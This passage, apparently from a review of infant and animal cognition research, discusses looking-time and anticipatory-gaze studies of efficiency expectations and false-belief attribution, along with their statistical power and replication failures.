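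The number of infants the study needs changes if researchers divide the difference in mean looking time by the standard deviation of the looking times themselves, as Wik did for most conditions. Infants who look for a long time at one event tend to look for a long time at the other, so the differences between their two looking times can vary less than the looking times do. The correlation between the two looking times averaged 0.66 in the experimental conditions where Wik could calculate it. With that correlation, the study needs about a third fewer infants.

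| Estimated effect | Infants needed if d uses the spread of differences | Infants needed if d uses the spread of looking times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (Wik, efficiency studies) | 42 | 29 |
| 0.290 (Kunin and colleagues, uncorrected) | 93 | 63 |
| 0.228 (selection model) | 151 | 103 |
| 0.166 (trim-and-fill) | 285 | 194 |

The reduction in sample size depends on the correlation, which Csibra and colleagues estimated at 0.42 in a 2016 analysis of looking-time data. At that value, detecting an effect of 0.29 would require about 108 infants by the second calculation.

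Typical studies are far smaller. The experimental conditions in Wik's review had 20.5 infants on average, and Kunin and colleagues' studies had 25. If the true effect is 0.29, as the first calculation suggests, a study of 25 infants has about a 30% chance of detecting it. With 20 infants, the observed effect must be at least 0.47 to reach significance, so a significant result would overstate a true effect of 0.29.

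Kunin and colleagues counted only the first test event of each kind. Many experiments show each event two or three times and average the looking times, which cancels some of the noise, so they may need fewer infants than the table implies. Even so, a single experiment with 20 infants is weak evidence, especially when it finds no difference. For the same reason, the pooled figure for controls is more useful than the result of any single control group.

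### An online replication and a second measure

Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, repeated Liu and Spelke's first experiment over video calls. Twenty-seven infants watched the jumping sphere at home on a laptop or tablet. An experimenter advanced the videos remotely, and two people who could not see the animations timed the infants' looks. The infants looked for an average of 19.68 seconds at the high, wasteful jump and 14.08 seconds at the low one (p = .012 with one influential infant removed, which did not change the conclusion). Infants in the original experiment had looked for about 16 and 11 seconds, which is almost the same relative difference.

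The replication shows that the result does not depend on one laboratory room. It does not confirm that six-month-olds have the expectation, because the infants were 6 to 13 months old and averaged over 10 months. The team also did not repeat the control experiments, so the online result alone cannot rule out that infants prefer higher and faster jumps. Shari Liu is an author of the original experiment, the replication and the meta-analysis, so a replication by researchers who had no part in the original would be more persuasive.

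Measuring pupil size could also help separate an infant's surprise during an action from puzzlement after it. Pupils widen when a person is aroused or concentrating, as well as when the light dims, and an eye tracker can record their size many times a second. Total looking time gives one number per trial, whereas pupil size might show whether an infant reacts when the sphere jumps or some time afterward.

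Researchers who analyze pupil data have to decide which moments to use as a baseline, how to fill gaps when an infant blinks or looks away, and which infants to exclude. When seven teams analyzed the same pupil recordings of infants watching a hand reach for one of two toys, two teams found no significant effect, and the other five disagreed about the pattern. Pupil size may become a useful check on looking time once researchers settle on an analysis in advance, but it cannot yet resolve the dispute.

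### The dispute over the method

These problems have led some psychologists to reject the method altogether. Markus Paulus argued in 2022 that infant researchers should no longer rely on violation of expectation. According to Kunin and colleagues, one of his objections is that infants look longer at the unexpected event in some experiments and at the expected one in others. If researchers can interpret either result as evidence of an expectation, looking time cannot test whether infants have one. Paulus also argues that visual features of the events can explain the differences in looking time.

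Kunin and colleagues' data count against the first objection, at least for the topics they studied. If the effects ran in both directions, the results should form two clusters, one above zero and one below, but they form a single cluster above zero. The missing papers weaken this reply, since some of them reported longer looking at the expected event. Experimenters can also guard against the objection by stating in advance which event infants should look at longer and by including a control group for which they predict no difference. The barrier experiments included such a control group from the beginning.

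Stahl and Kibbe (2022), in *Great expectations*, treat the dispute as one about construct validity, which is whether a method measures what researchers say it measures. A pooled effect above zero shows that infants reliably distinguish the two events, but it does not show that they do so because of what they expected.

One way to test the method's validity is to check whether longer looking goes along with other signs of surprise. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), defending the method in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, argue that surprise leads infants to learn because an unexpected event prompts them to revise their working model of the world. An online study described by Chuey and colleagues fits this view. Infants looked longer at an object that seemed to defy gravity, and they were then more likely to learn about an object's properties. It is less clear why they would have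 learned more if they had only been drawn to an unusual sight. The same study did not reproduce the classic finding that infants look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, possibly because video on a small screen differs from a live event.

This evidence concerns falling objects rather than agents. A comparable test of the efficiency principle would show infants one agent that jumps wastefully and another that jumps efficiently, then measure whether they learn more about the wasteful one.

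## Eye movements that anticipate an action

A person who expects a hand to reach for a cup will often look at the cup before the hand arrives. Psychologists call this anticipatory looking, and they can record it with an eye tracker, a camera system that measures where someone is looking many times a second. Unlike a long look at a finished event, an anticipatory look can't be a response to the outcome, because it happens before the hand reaches the cup.

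Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, applied the measure to a live action. An experimenter sat across a table from 104 twelve-month-olds, took a hat off a toy pig and put it back on, four times. A look counted as predictive if the infant's gaze reached the top of the pig's head before the hat did. The infant also had to look at the hat for at least a tenth of a second beforehand, which ruled out infants who had been staring at the pig all along. The infants did look ahead, although the hat was in motion for only about 0.6 seconds. The hand rested with the hat in view for over a second before it moved, and the researchers counted looks made during that wait, which gave the infants more time to look ahead.

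An early look does not prove that the viewer predicted the action. Infants glance around, and if an action could end in either of two places, half of random glances will land on the right one. Experiments with two possible endings therefore compare the share of correct looks with 50%.

### Gaze that arrives before the hand

When people stack blocks, they look at each block before they grasp it and then at the spot where they will put it before their hand gets there. Flanagan and Johansson (2003), in *Action plans used in action observation*, found that people watching someone else stack blocks move their eyes in much the same way, looking at each spot before the other person's hand reaches it. They took this as support for direct matching, but an observer who had worked out the goal first, as in Csibra's action reconstruction, would also look at the next spot early.

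In *Infants predict other people's action goals*, Falck-Ytter, Gredebäck and von Hofsten (2006) found that twelve-month-olds who watched a hand put objects into a container looked at the container before the hand got there, but six-month-olds did not. Kanakogi and Itakura (2011) found that infants begin to look ahead of a grasping hand at about the age when they begin to grasp things themselves. The infants did not look ahead of a mechanical claw.

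Both results are consistent with motor simulation, but infants who are learning to grasp have also seen far more hands than claws grasp things. Hunnius and Bekkering found that even six-month-olds look toward the mouth when someone lifts a cup and toward the ear when someone lifts a phone. Few infants that age have used a phone, but they have often watched their parents use one, which suggests that seeing where an object usually goes can be enough for them to look there in advance. Training studies can separate the effects of doing and seeing better than age comparisons can, and some laboratories record motor activity along with gaze.

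The container experiment also cannot show whether infants understood that the hand was putting things away or just expected it to repeat its movement, as Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Infants’ perception of goal-directed actions*. The hand moved along the same path to the same place every time, so infants would have looked at the container just as early in either case.

### The goal or the path

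*Infants generate goal-based action predictions* (Cannon and Woodward, 2012) adapted Woodward's earlier test with two toys to separate the goal of a reach from its movement. Eleven-month-olds saw a hand reach three times for the same one of two objects. The objects then changed places, and the hand began to reach again but stopped before turning toward either. The infants looked at the object the hand had grasped before, in its new place, but did not do so when a claw did the reaching. This seemed to show that infants use a person's goal to predict a movement they have never seen.

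Daum and colleagues obtained a different result in the same year with an animated fish that swam behind a screen on its way to one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, nine- and twelve-month-olds expected the fish to reappear on its old path. Two-year-olds showed no clear preference for path or goal, and only three-year-olds and adults looked toward the old goal in its new place.

Ganglmayer and colleagues tested which difference between the two experiments mattered. Over five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, they began with Daum's fish and changed the scene step by step until it matched Cannon and Woodward's film as closely as they could manage. The original film was not available, so they shot a new one with a green frog and a red ball, using one of the original clips to get the timing right. The table shows the infants' first looks after the swap. The last column uses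 Cannon and Woodward's measure, the average share of an infant's anticipatory looks that went to the goal. An infant who looked at random would score 0.50.

| Agent and scene | Infants | Looks to the old place | Looks to the goal | Average share to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, passes behind a screen | 24 | 51 | 28 | 0.34 (p = .015) |
| Fish, always visible | 24 | 47 | 37 | 0.45 (p = .482) |
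| Human hand, animated toys | 32 | 65 | 45 | 0.43 (p = .137) |
| Human hand, with the original's faster timing | 32 | 83 | 36 | 0.29 (p < .001) |
| Human hand, new film closest to the original | 32 | 66 | 44 | 0.44 (p = .363) |

Infants did not favor the goal in any of the five experiments. In a sixth experiment, run in another laboratory, 34 eleven-month-olds watched both a reaching hand and an animated pig that walked down a forked path. They looked equally often toward the two objects when they watched the hand, but looked toward the old path when they watched the pig. Across all six experiments, infants made 423 looks to the old place and 258 to the goal, and the pooled effect was small to medium (r = −0.24, 95% confidence interval −0.38 to −0.09).

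Ganglmayer and colleagues conclude that infants anticipate paths and not goals, but the evidence that they anticipate paths is weaker than the evidence that they don't anticipate goals. On Cannon and Woodward's measure, infants clearly preferred the old place in two of the five experiments and were at chance in the other three, including the closest replication. Infants in the closest replication did favor the old place on a test of the raw number of looks (p = .036), but each infant could contribute up to four looks, and the test counts every look as if it came from a different infant, which overstates the certainty of the result. When the researchers compared scores infant by infant, the difference was not significant (p = .13). One of the team, Markus Paulus, is also the critic who wants researchers to give up violation of expectation, so the replication comes from people with a position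 in the dispute, as does much of the work on the other side.

A lack of early looks cannot explain these results. In the first three experiments, infants looked ahead on 91% to 95% of test trials. In the sixth experiment, which also included 32-month-olds and adults, participants looked ahead on 280 of 312 trials with the hand (90%) and 270 of 312 with the pig (87%). The infants had also learned from the repeated reaches, since by the last reach before the swap they looked at the correct object far more often than at the other. With the first fish, for example, they looked at the correct object on 58% of trials and at the other on 14%.

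Adults looked toward the pig's old goal, as expected. Surprisingly, when they watched the hand, they looked first at the old place, where the new object now lay (p = .02), and so did the 32-month-olds. In 2017, Pfundmair and colleagues found that adults looked to the old goal in a version of the same test. Adults understand reaching for a ball, so infants who look to the old place may understand goals too.

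One possible reason is that the reaches did not make the goal clear. The hand had reached for the ball five times, and the ball was always in the upper position, so the goal could have been either the ball or whatever was at the top. In another study, Paulus and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by occasionally changing the goal's position while children watched an agent walk to it, and these children did look ahead to the goal. Ganglmayer and colleagues mention a second possibility, that a hand entering an empty white scene from the side is too abstract. Several experiments showing a whole person at a table have found that infants look to the goal, but toddlers have been less consistent in that setting. In one such study, two-year-olds favored neither object, and in another, 21-month-olds looked to the goal on the first test trial and at random on the second.

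Ganglmayer's team also considered whether Cannon and Woodward's infants might have been better at following films because they watched more television. They asked 22 parents of twelve-month-olds and found that 23% of the infants watched any, for an average of four minutes. American infants spent about an hour a day in front of a screen. But German toddlers and adults did no better than the infants, so Ganglmayer and colleagues doubt that television is the main reason for the different results.

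The swap test measures whether infants remember a goal and use it in time to direct their eyes. Like Woodward's original, it does not test the efficiency principle. In Woodward's looking-time experiment, six- and nine-month-olds looked longer at a reach for the new toy than at a reach for the old one, yet twelve-month-olds do not reliably look toward the old toy in advance. One explanation is that infants use a goal to judge a reach they have already seen, but not to predict one. Another is that they may know the goal but be too slow to use it before the hand arrives. Consistent with this, Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward found that 15-month-olds took longer to start a look toward the goal than a look along the old path.

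### Habit or efficiency

Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011) tested efficiency more directly in *The role of frequency information and teleological reasoning in infants' and adults' action prediction*, where the path an agent had taken before differed from the efficient one. Nine-month-olds looked ahead to the familiar path. If infants of that age had truly predicted the straight path in the barrier experiment, one would expect them to look ahead to the efficient path here.

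Schuwerk and Paulus (2015) found that children, adolescents and adults look ahead to an agent's efficient path, but only after they have seen the agent take it often. Adults can certainly work out which of two paths is shorter, but without that experience they do not seem to use this knowledge to guide their gaze.

This is a problem for the teleological account only if efficiency reasoning is supposed to guide every prediction. If learned links supply the first guess, as Csibra and Gergely propose, early eye movements would reflect that guess and looking times would reflect the slower check for efficiency. But if infants' fast predictions come from habit, the looking-time experiments are better evidence that infants can judge actions than that they can foresee them.

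In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024) showed infants two actions equally often, so that the infants could not predict the agent's choice from habit. In their animation, a small blue agent stood in front of a long wall with a red ball behind it. A door in the wall sank into the floor, and the agent went through the gap to the ball. The door and ball were close by on some trials, at 3 units along the wall, and farther away on others, at 7 units. The test then showed both doors and both balls together. The agent started to move, and the film froze for ten seconds before its direction was clear.

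When the 48 infants, aged 14 to 16 months, looked at the two balls, they spent 60.6% of that time on the nearer one. The Bayes factor against equal looking was 73.6, strong evidence for a preference. To check that infants were not just looking at whatever their gaze reached first as it moved away from the agent, the researchers also showed them the two open doors with no balls behind them. The nearer door received 53.5% of the looking time, and the Bayes factor of 0.4 slightly favored no preference.

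The planned direct comparison of the two conditions gave a Bayes factor of 0.8, which favors neither a difference nor the absence of one. The two results look convincing separately, but a clear preference in one condition and an unclear one in the other does not establish that the conditions differ. While the film was still moving, infants looked more at the nearer option whether or not there were balls, which suggests that position alone attracts some looks.

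The infants might also have been searching for a ball and stopped at the first one they found, which would usually be the nearer one. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues acknowledge that their control cannot exclude this. They suggest a test in which an obstacle makes the ball closest in a straight line harder to reach than the other. Another weakness is that the measure adds up all looking during the ten-second freeze and does not record where the infant looked first. It shows which ball interested infants while they waited, which is weaker evidence of prediction than a glance that reaches the target before a moving hand does.

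The same group had earlier found no such preference in ten-month-olds, who looked equally long whether an agent jumped a low wall to reach one object or a high wall to reach another. In another looking-time study, Scott and Baillargeon (2013) found that 16-month-olds looked longer when an agent chose the goal that took more steps. The infants in the eye-tracking study were older than the ten-month-olds, which may explain the difference. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues also suggest that predicting an action may be easier than judging a finished one as wasteful. That judgment requires comparing the action with one that did not happen, and children find this harder than thinking about two things that might still happen. If prediction is easier, eye movements should reveal expectations of efficiency earlier than looking times do. The experiments with swapped objects and repeated paths seem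 to show the reverse, so the difficulty probably depends on whether the infant has a habit to overcome.

### What the agent knows

The teleological and intentional stances make different predictions only when the agent is mistaken about the scene, and in the cases discussed so far, the agent has known as much as the observer. *Action anticipation through attribution of false belief by 2-year-olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) used eye movements to test which stance young children take. Its findings became some of the main evidence for the view that children attribute beliefs to others long before age four, when most can answer questions about those beliefs.

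The children watched a film of a woman behind a panel with two windows and a box under each. A bear puppet put a ball in one of the boxes while she looked on. The windows lit up, a sound played, and shortly afterward she reached through the window above the ball. The children saw this twice, with the ball on the left and then on the right. The second time, they could tell from the light and sound that she was about to reach, so a child who looked first at the right-hand window seemed to have predicted the reach. Southgate and colleagues analyzed only the children who looked there first.

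In the test, the woman turned away at some point, and the puppet took the ball off the scene while she was not looking. With the ball gone, children had no reason to look at its real location. There were two versions:

- The puppet moved the ball from left to right while she watched and removed it after she had turned away. She should believe it is on the right.
- The puppet put the ball on the left while she watched, and after she had turned away it moved the ball to the right and then removed it. She should believe it is on the left.

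A child who looks where the ball was last would pass only the first version. Southgate and colleagues tested 36 children and kept 20, ten in each version. Most of them looked first at the window that matched the woman's false belief. Researchers have since adapted the method for older children, adults and apes.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the study in Copenhagen and Budapest with the original film and 160 two-year-olds. Two of the original researchers, Southgate and Csibra, took part. The team registered its analysis in advance and excluded 70 children for inattention, procedural errors or not looking at either side during the test. The table below compares the children's first looks with those in the original study.

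| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correct look before the second reach, no false belief involved | 20 of 31 (65%) | 49 of 90 (54%) |
| Correct look in the false-belief test | Most of 20 | 22 of 49 (45%) |

In the replication, children who passed the first step looked at the correct window in the test no more often than expected by chance (p = .568). They did so in 15 of 31 cases in the first version and in 7 of 18 in the second. Their total looking time did not favor the correct window either. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the original effect is not reliable and that nobody should cite it as evidence that two-year-olds ascribe false beliefs.

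The first step had also failed. When the woman had seen what the children had seen, only 54% of them looked at the window above the ball, which is about what guessing would produce. Even the original 65% is weaker evidence than it seemed, since 31 children looking at random would produce 20 or more correct looks about 7% of the time. The procedure was supposed to pick out children who were predicting the reach, but it may mostly have picked out children who happened to glance to the right.

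In *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction in 2- to 4-year-old children*, Kaltefleiter and colleagues (2022) followed 185 children and tested them at ages two, three and four with a different false-belief film that had worked in an earlier study. The children looked to the correct side more often than chance in one false-belief condition and less often than chance in the other, and their combined score did not exceed chance at any age. A child who ascribes beliefs should succeed in both conditions, so the mixed result suggests that something simpler, such as the last place the object had been, guided their eyes.

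Zimmer's 2025 dissertation, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, cites a 2018 review by Kulke and Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished attempts to replicate implicit theory-of-mind findings. Of these attempts, 36 used anticipatory looking. Failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes.

The follow-up project, ManyBabies 2, is a collaboration of dozens of laboratories that includes researchers who had reported the original effects and researchers who had failed to repeat them. The group began with a simpler question than false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) tested whether people's early looks differ when an agent knows something and when it does not. Someone who considers the agent's knowledge should look ahead to the target more consistently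 when the agent knows where it is. Pilot studies first established that both toddlers and adults look ahead to the agent's goal when the agent's knowledge makes no difference.

The main study included 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults' looks differed clearly depending on whether the agent was knowledgeable or ignorant, but the toddlers' looks did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted.

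### Why toddlers fail

Toddlers may fail because they do not yet consider what others know. If so, they would take only the teleological stance and look to the target's real location whether or not the agent could know where it is.

The other explanation is that the task is at fault. A film gives children little reason to predict what will happen, and if they don't try, their eye movements won't show what they could predict. Kampis and colleagues favor this explanation for their own results and call their null findings uninterpretable. They note that adults also look to the wrong place in some versions of the false-belief film. In a study by Wang and Leslie, young children and adults both looked correctly when the object had left the scene, and both failed when it had only moved to the other box. The adults failed even though adults know that a person who missed the move will look in the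 old box.

By a rough calculation, the replication had little chance of detecting an understanding of false beliefs. If some of the 90 children truly predicted the woman's reach in the second film and the rest guessed, a success rate of 54% implies about 8 predictors and 82 guessers, half of whom guessed correctly. The 49 children who went on to the analysis would then include 8 predictors and 41 guessers. Even if all 8 predictors understood false beliefs perfectly, the group would be expected to score about 58% in the test, and a study of that size would detect such a small difference from chance only about one time in six.

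That argument works well for the two-lab replication but less well for ManyBabies 2. The toddlers in its pilots did look ahead to goals, and Zimmer describes another study in which 125 toddlers of the same age did so at home, in front of a webcam, only slightly less often than children in the laboratory. A general lack of anticipation therefore probably doesn't explain why the toddlers failed to tell knowledge from ignorance. Defenders of early competence need a narrower explanation, such as that the toddlers lost track of what the agent had seen, or that they looked where they themselves knew the target was. Both are plausible, but these data don't independently support either. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or could not show it.

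The toddler results remove much of the evidence that had persuaded many psychologists that two-year-olds ascribe beliefs, but they do not show that two-year-olds cannot do so. Some of the remaining evidence comes from looking times and from tasks in which children help or inform an adult, and several of those findings have also had replication problems. The safer conclusion is that toddlers' anticipatory looks can follow an agent's goal, but researchers have yet to show reliably that those looks follow what the agent knows or believes.

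### What the adult result establishes

The adult results in ManyBabies 2 show that the method can work. The 703 adults, tested in many laboratories, moved their eyes before an action ended in ways that depended on what the agent knew. The film can therefore at least convey the difference between knowing and not knowing, even if toddlers find it harder to follow.

The study also bears on Csibra and Gergely's suspicion that adults mostly predict actions without considering mental states until they have reason to. The adults here did consider what the agent knew, but the film gave them a reason to, because it showed little besides an agent who either knew or did not know where its target was. The study does not show how often people consider knowledge in everyday situations, such as watching a stranger cross a street.

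Testing whether observers track what an agent knows is less demanding than testing whether they track what it believes. If an agent doesn't know where an object is, the observer has no particular place to expect the agent to go, and to pass the test she only needs to look less consistently to the object's real location. But if the agent is wrong about where the object is, she has to expect the agent to go to a specific place where she knows the object is not. Schuwerk and colleagues regard testing false beliefs as the next step for research with adults.

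The result also doesn't distinguish between accounts of how people predict actions. An adult could have planned on the agent's behalf, treating its ignorance as a constraint on its actions, as a wall would be. She could have imagined herself in its position and realized that she wouldn't know where to go. Or she could have learned from watching other people that they go straight to an object when they have seen where it is and search for it when they haven't. All three processes would produce the same eye movements, so to tell them apart, researchers would need an agent whose knowledge limits it in a way that the observer has neither experienced herself nor observed in others.

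## Expectations of efficient action in monkeys, apes and other animals

By six months, human infants have heard people talk and watched them reach for things in sensible ways. Monkeys and apes have no language, and many grow up with little human contact. If they also expect others to take the most efficient way to a goal, the efficiency principle cannot depend on language or a human upbringing. Researchers can also test whether this expectation depends on motor simulation by showing animals actions that their own bodies cannot perform.

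Successes are more informative than failures, because an animal may fail when a film bores it or when it doesn't care what a human hand is doing. But most of the animals that succeed live in captivity or see people every day, so their success is better evidence about whether expecting efficient action requires language than about how much experience it requires.

### The barrier test with chimpanzees

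In a study published in 2004, the psychologist Claudia Uller gave the barrier test to four infant chimpanzees, aged five to eleven months, in a Louisiana nursery. The infants sat in a high chair or on a caretaker's lap, and a metronome kept every trial to about ten seconds. Uller had retracted an earlier version with adult chimpanzees, who could walk around during the test, because some trials had run longer than others.

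The chimpanzees watched a scene much like the one shown to infants, in which a blue block crossed a wall to reach a red ball. In the control condition, the wall again stood out of the way. After four showings, the wall disappeared, and the chimpanzees saw the old curved path and a new straight one. All four animals took part in both conditions, four to six weeks apart.

| Where the wall had been | Mean looking, old curved path | Mean looking, new straight path |
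|---|---|---|
| In the block's way | 6.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Behind the block | 2.7 s | 5.7 s |

The first row matches the pattern in human infants. In the control condition, infants show no preference, while the chimpanzees showed a nonsignificant preference for the new path. Because the preference reversed between conditions, a preference for novelty or familiarity cannot explain the results. If the chimpanzees had looked at random, the chance of all four showing the same reversal would have been about 1 in 128.

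The results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but four animals from one nursery are weak evidence about chimpanzees in general. Uller called the results promising but declined to conclude that chimpanzees understand intentions. Like the infants' responses to the ball and the box, the results count against direct matching.

### Odd actions with and without a reason

Other researchers have asked whether animals notice when circumstances force someone to act oddly. In the largest such experiment, described in the Harvard Gazette's *Primates expect others to act rationally* (2007), Justin Wood, Marc Hauser and colleagues tested more than 120 cotton-top tamarins, rhesus macaques and chimpanzees. An experimenter showed each animal two containers that might hold food, acted on one of them and let the animal choose.

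In the first test, the experimenter either grasped a container or let the back of his hand flop onto it as if by accident. All three species chose the grasped container more often. In the second test, he touched a container with his elbow while his hands were either full or empty. The animals chose that container more often when his hands were full. An animal that simply links a touch with food should treat both touches alike, and according to the abstract, reprinted in Bownds (2007), *Nonhuman primates perceive human goals*, the findings rule out simple associative accounts. That claim seems too strong, because the two scenes also look different. For example, empty hands might distract an animal from the elbow, or the animals might have learned to associate people carrying things with food.

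Harvard found Hauser responsible for scientific misconduct in 2010. Kumar and Wu's *Harvard Professor Marc Hauser Replicates Findings in Study Cited in Misconduct Investigation* reports that the study's raw data for the rhesus monkeys were missing and that Wood told the journal *Science*. Wood and Hauser then reran the rhesus experiments, and *Science* published the replication in 2011 after a new round of peer review. Retraction Watch's *Former Harvard psychology prof Marc Hauser committed misconduct in four NIH grants* (2012) reproduces a later finding by the US Office of Research Integrity that the original paper contained a false statement. The paper claimed that the experimenters could recognize every monkey by its markings, but they could recognize only half, so they may have tested some monkeys twice. The replication supports the rhesus result, but two of the original researchers carried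 it out, and it did not include the tamarins or the chimpanzees.

Experiments in other species have had mixed results. Prétôt and colleagues (2018) review several and report that Tonkean macaques, unlike the three species in the Harvard study, did not seem to distinguish intended from accidental actions. But Tonkean macaques did respond to constraints in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, a 2017 study by Canteloup and Meunier. A person failed to hand over food either because she was unwilling or because a physical barrier stopped her, and the monkeys grabbed at her hand and threatened her more when she was unwilling. They got no food in either case, so they were responding to the person's behavior or the obstacle. A monkey could do this by learning which movements usually come before food, without working out what the barrier made impossible.

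Researchers also use imitation to test these expectations. If a man with free hands presses a switch with his forehead, an observer may suspect that the forehead matters and copy him. If his hands are full, he used his forehead because he couldn't use his hands, and an observer with free hands should use them. In 2007, David Buttelmann and colleagues showed chimpanzees a person operating six devices in unusual ways, and the chimpanzees copied the unusual method more often when the person's hands had been free. But these chimpanzees were enculturated, meaning that humans had raised them in close daily contact, so the result cannot show whether apes without that upbringing would do the same.

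Friederike Range, Zsófia Virányi and Ludwig Huber published a similar result for dogs in the same year. A trained dog pulled a rod with her paw to release food, though dogs usually prefer to use their mouths. Dogs that watched her do this with an empty mouth tended to use a paw too, while dogs that saw her do it with a ball in her mouth tended to use their mouths. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues repeated the experiment with added controls in 2011 and could not reproduce the effect. Range's team replied that dogs imitate selectively but not necessarily rationally, which drops the claim about efficiency. The ball could also have drawn the dogs' attention away from the demonstrator's paw.

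### Following a goal to a new place

Many animal researchers have used Woodward's test with two swapped objects, which bears on goals but not on efficiency.

Common marmosets, small South American monkeys, seem to treat the actions of humans, other marmosets and a monkey-like robot as directed at a goal, but not the movements of inanimate objects. Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026) summarize two studies with this result, by Judith Burkart and colleagues (2012) and Aleksandra Kupferberg and colleagues (2013), in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*. Similarly, the younger infants expected efficient action from a humanoid robot but not from a box.

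In a 2014 eye-tracking study by Kano and Call, bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans watched a hand reach for one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, the apes looked ahead to the same object in its new position, not to the place where the hand had gone before. In five experiments, Ganglmayer and colleagues did not find this in twelve-month-old humans. Apes may be better at the task than infants, or the ape result may be as hard to replicate as an earlier, similar finding in infants.

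The effect is small in macaques. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, tested free-ranging macaques: 38 Barbary macaques in a British park and 59 rhesus macaques on a Puerto Rican island. The monkeys looked for 2.99 seconds when a person reached for the new object and 2.79 seconds when she reached for the old one. This difference was reliable only when the researchers pooled the two species. Every monkey saw the events in the same order, which makes individuals easier to compare but means that any effect of order can't be separated from the effect of surprise.

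Monkeys may also look longer for reasons other than surprise. *Social evaluation of skilfulness in Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana) and brown capuchins*, published in January 2026, tested what monkeys expected from a skilful and an unskilled person. In the second test, they looked at the skilful person for 6.44 seconds and the unskilled one for 2.91, presumably because they were more interested in the person who was likely to get something done. In a reaching task, too, a monkey may look longer at whichever object it wants.

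Studies of whether dogs expect an actor to keep its goal have had mixed results. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2014) found that dogs looked longer when a person switched to a new object but not when a black box did. Lonardo and colleagues (2024) showed dogs films of a hand or a claw reaching for an object, and of a person or a box kicking one. The dogs' eye movements gave no sign that they expected either kind of actor to keep its goal, and they seemed more inclined to expect the actor to return to the same place.

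Gedai and colleagues then staged the test live with 80 dogs, 20 in each of four groups. One group watched a woman. The other three watched a small robot or toy car that had earlier come when a person called it, started and stopped by itself, or only glided past at constant speed with its starts and stops hidden. The actor went to the same object about ten times and stood beside it for seven seconds each time. The experimenters then swapped the two objects' positions. Dogs in all groups looked more at the object the actor had approached before, both before the actor turned toward either object and when it went to the other one.

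The last group was meant to be the control, but it behaved like the others. Gedai and colleagues suggest that the dogs reclassified the gliding vehicle as animate after seeing it start moving on its own. Alternatively, dogs may look at whatever object an actor has spent a long time beside, but that alone would not explain why they did not prefer the old goal when the actor went to it. The anticipation result rests on a small part of the data, since in about four out of five cases the statistical model attributed a score of zero to dogs not looking at the objects.

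Among more distant species, newly hatched chicks and zebrafish prefer to look at or approach things that move like living creatures, for instance by starting from rest. This preference could help a young animal find agents to learn about, but it involves no expectation about where an agent will go. Nobody seems to have tested whether birds or fish expect efficient action, using something like the barrier scene.

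### What the other animal knows

Many primates take account of what another individual has seen. For instance, low-ranking chimpanzees go for food that a dominant chimpanzee cannot see. According to *Do Non-human Primates Really Represent Others' Ignorance* (2019), primates are good at predicting what a knowledgeable agent will do, but there is no clear evidence that they predict what an ignorant one will do. In looking-time tests, rhesus monkeys look longer when a person who saw a fruit go into one box reaches into the other. When the person did not see the fruit's last move, the monkeys look about equally long whichever box she reaches into.

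This pattern doesn't fit the teleological stance in its simplest form, in which the person's knowledge makes no difference. The monkeys make a prediction only if she has seen the fruit's position, so they track some relation between the agent and the object. They seem not to work out what a mistaken person would do. However, when monkeys look equally at two boxes, they might expect either reach or neither, and researchers have begun adding an irrelevant third box to find out which.

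Apes may take that further step. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Kano and colleagues adapted the false-belief film that Southgate and colleagues had made for two-year-olds and showed it to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. A person in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks, then left while the man looking for him was away. When the man came back, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he should have believed the costumed person was hiding. In a second film, with an object hidden in a box, 17 of 22 looked first where the searcher should have believed the object was. If the apes were guessing, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 5 about 2% of the time.

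Hayashi and colleagues (2020) reported the same kind of early look in macaques. They then silenced cells in the monkeys' medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, with a drug that acts only on genetically altered cells. The looking bias disappeared, although the monkeys could still follow moving objects and remember where things were. This ties the early look to a brain region that people also use when they think about others' thoughts, but it does not show what the monkeys were computing. Schwob and colleagues (2025) still write that there is no evidence that macaques attribute false beliefs, citing looking-time studies. Those studies conflict with the early-look results, which came from the method that failed with toddlers when Kampis and colleagues used it.

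The standing objection is that animals follow rules about behavior, so an ape could expect people to search where they last faced an object without having any concept of belief. Povinelli and Henley (2020) accept that animals represent the social world richly and recombine what they know flexibly, but argue that these representations are limited to what the animal can perceive. Cecilia Heyes suggested a simpler explanation, that movement in the films directs the apes' gaze. Krupenye and colleagues responded by replacing the actors with plain shapes, and the apes no longer looked in anticipation.

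Kano and colleagues designed a cleverer test of behavioral rules in 2019. Apes first handled a barrier that looked solid from a distance. For some apes it was opaque, while for others it was transparent from close up. All the apes then watched the same film of a man standing behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had handled the opaque barrier expected him to search in the wrong place. The man's behavior was identical for both groups, so no rule about it can explain the difference. The apes must have drawn on their own experience of the barrier, as decision simulation predicts. However, they may have learned from that experience that the barrier blocks the view and treated this as a constraint on the man, and the experiment does not rule this out.

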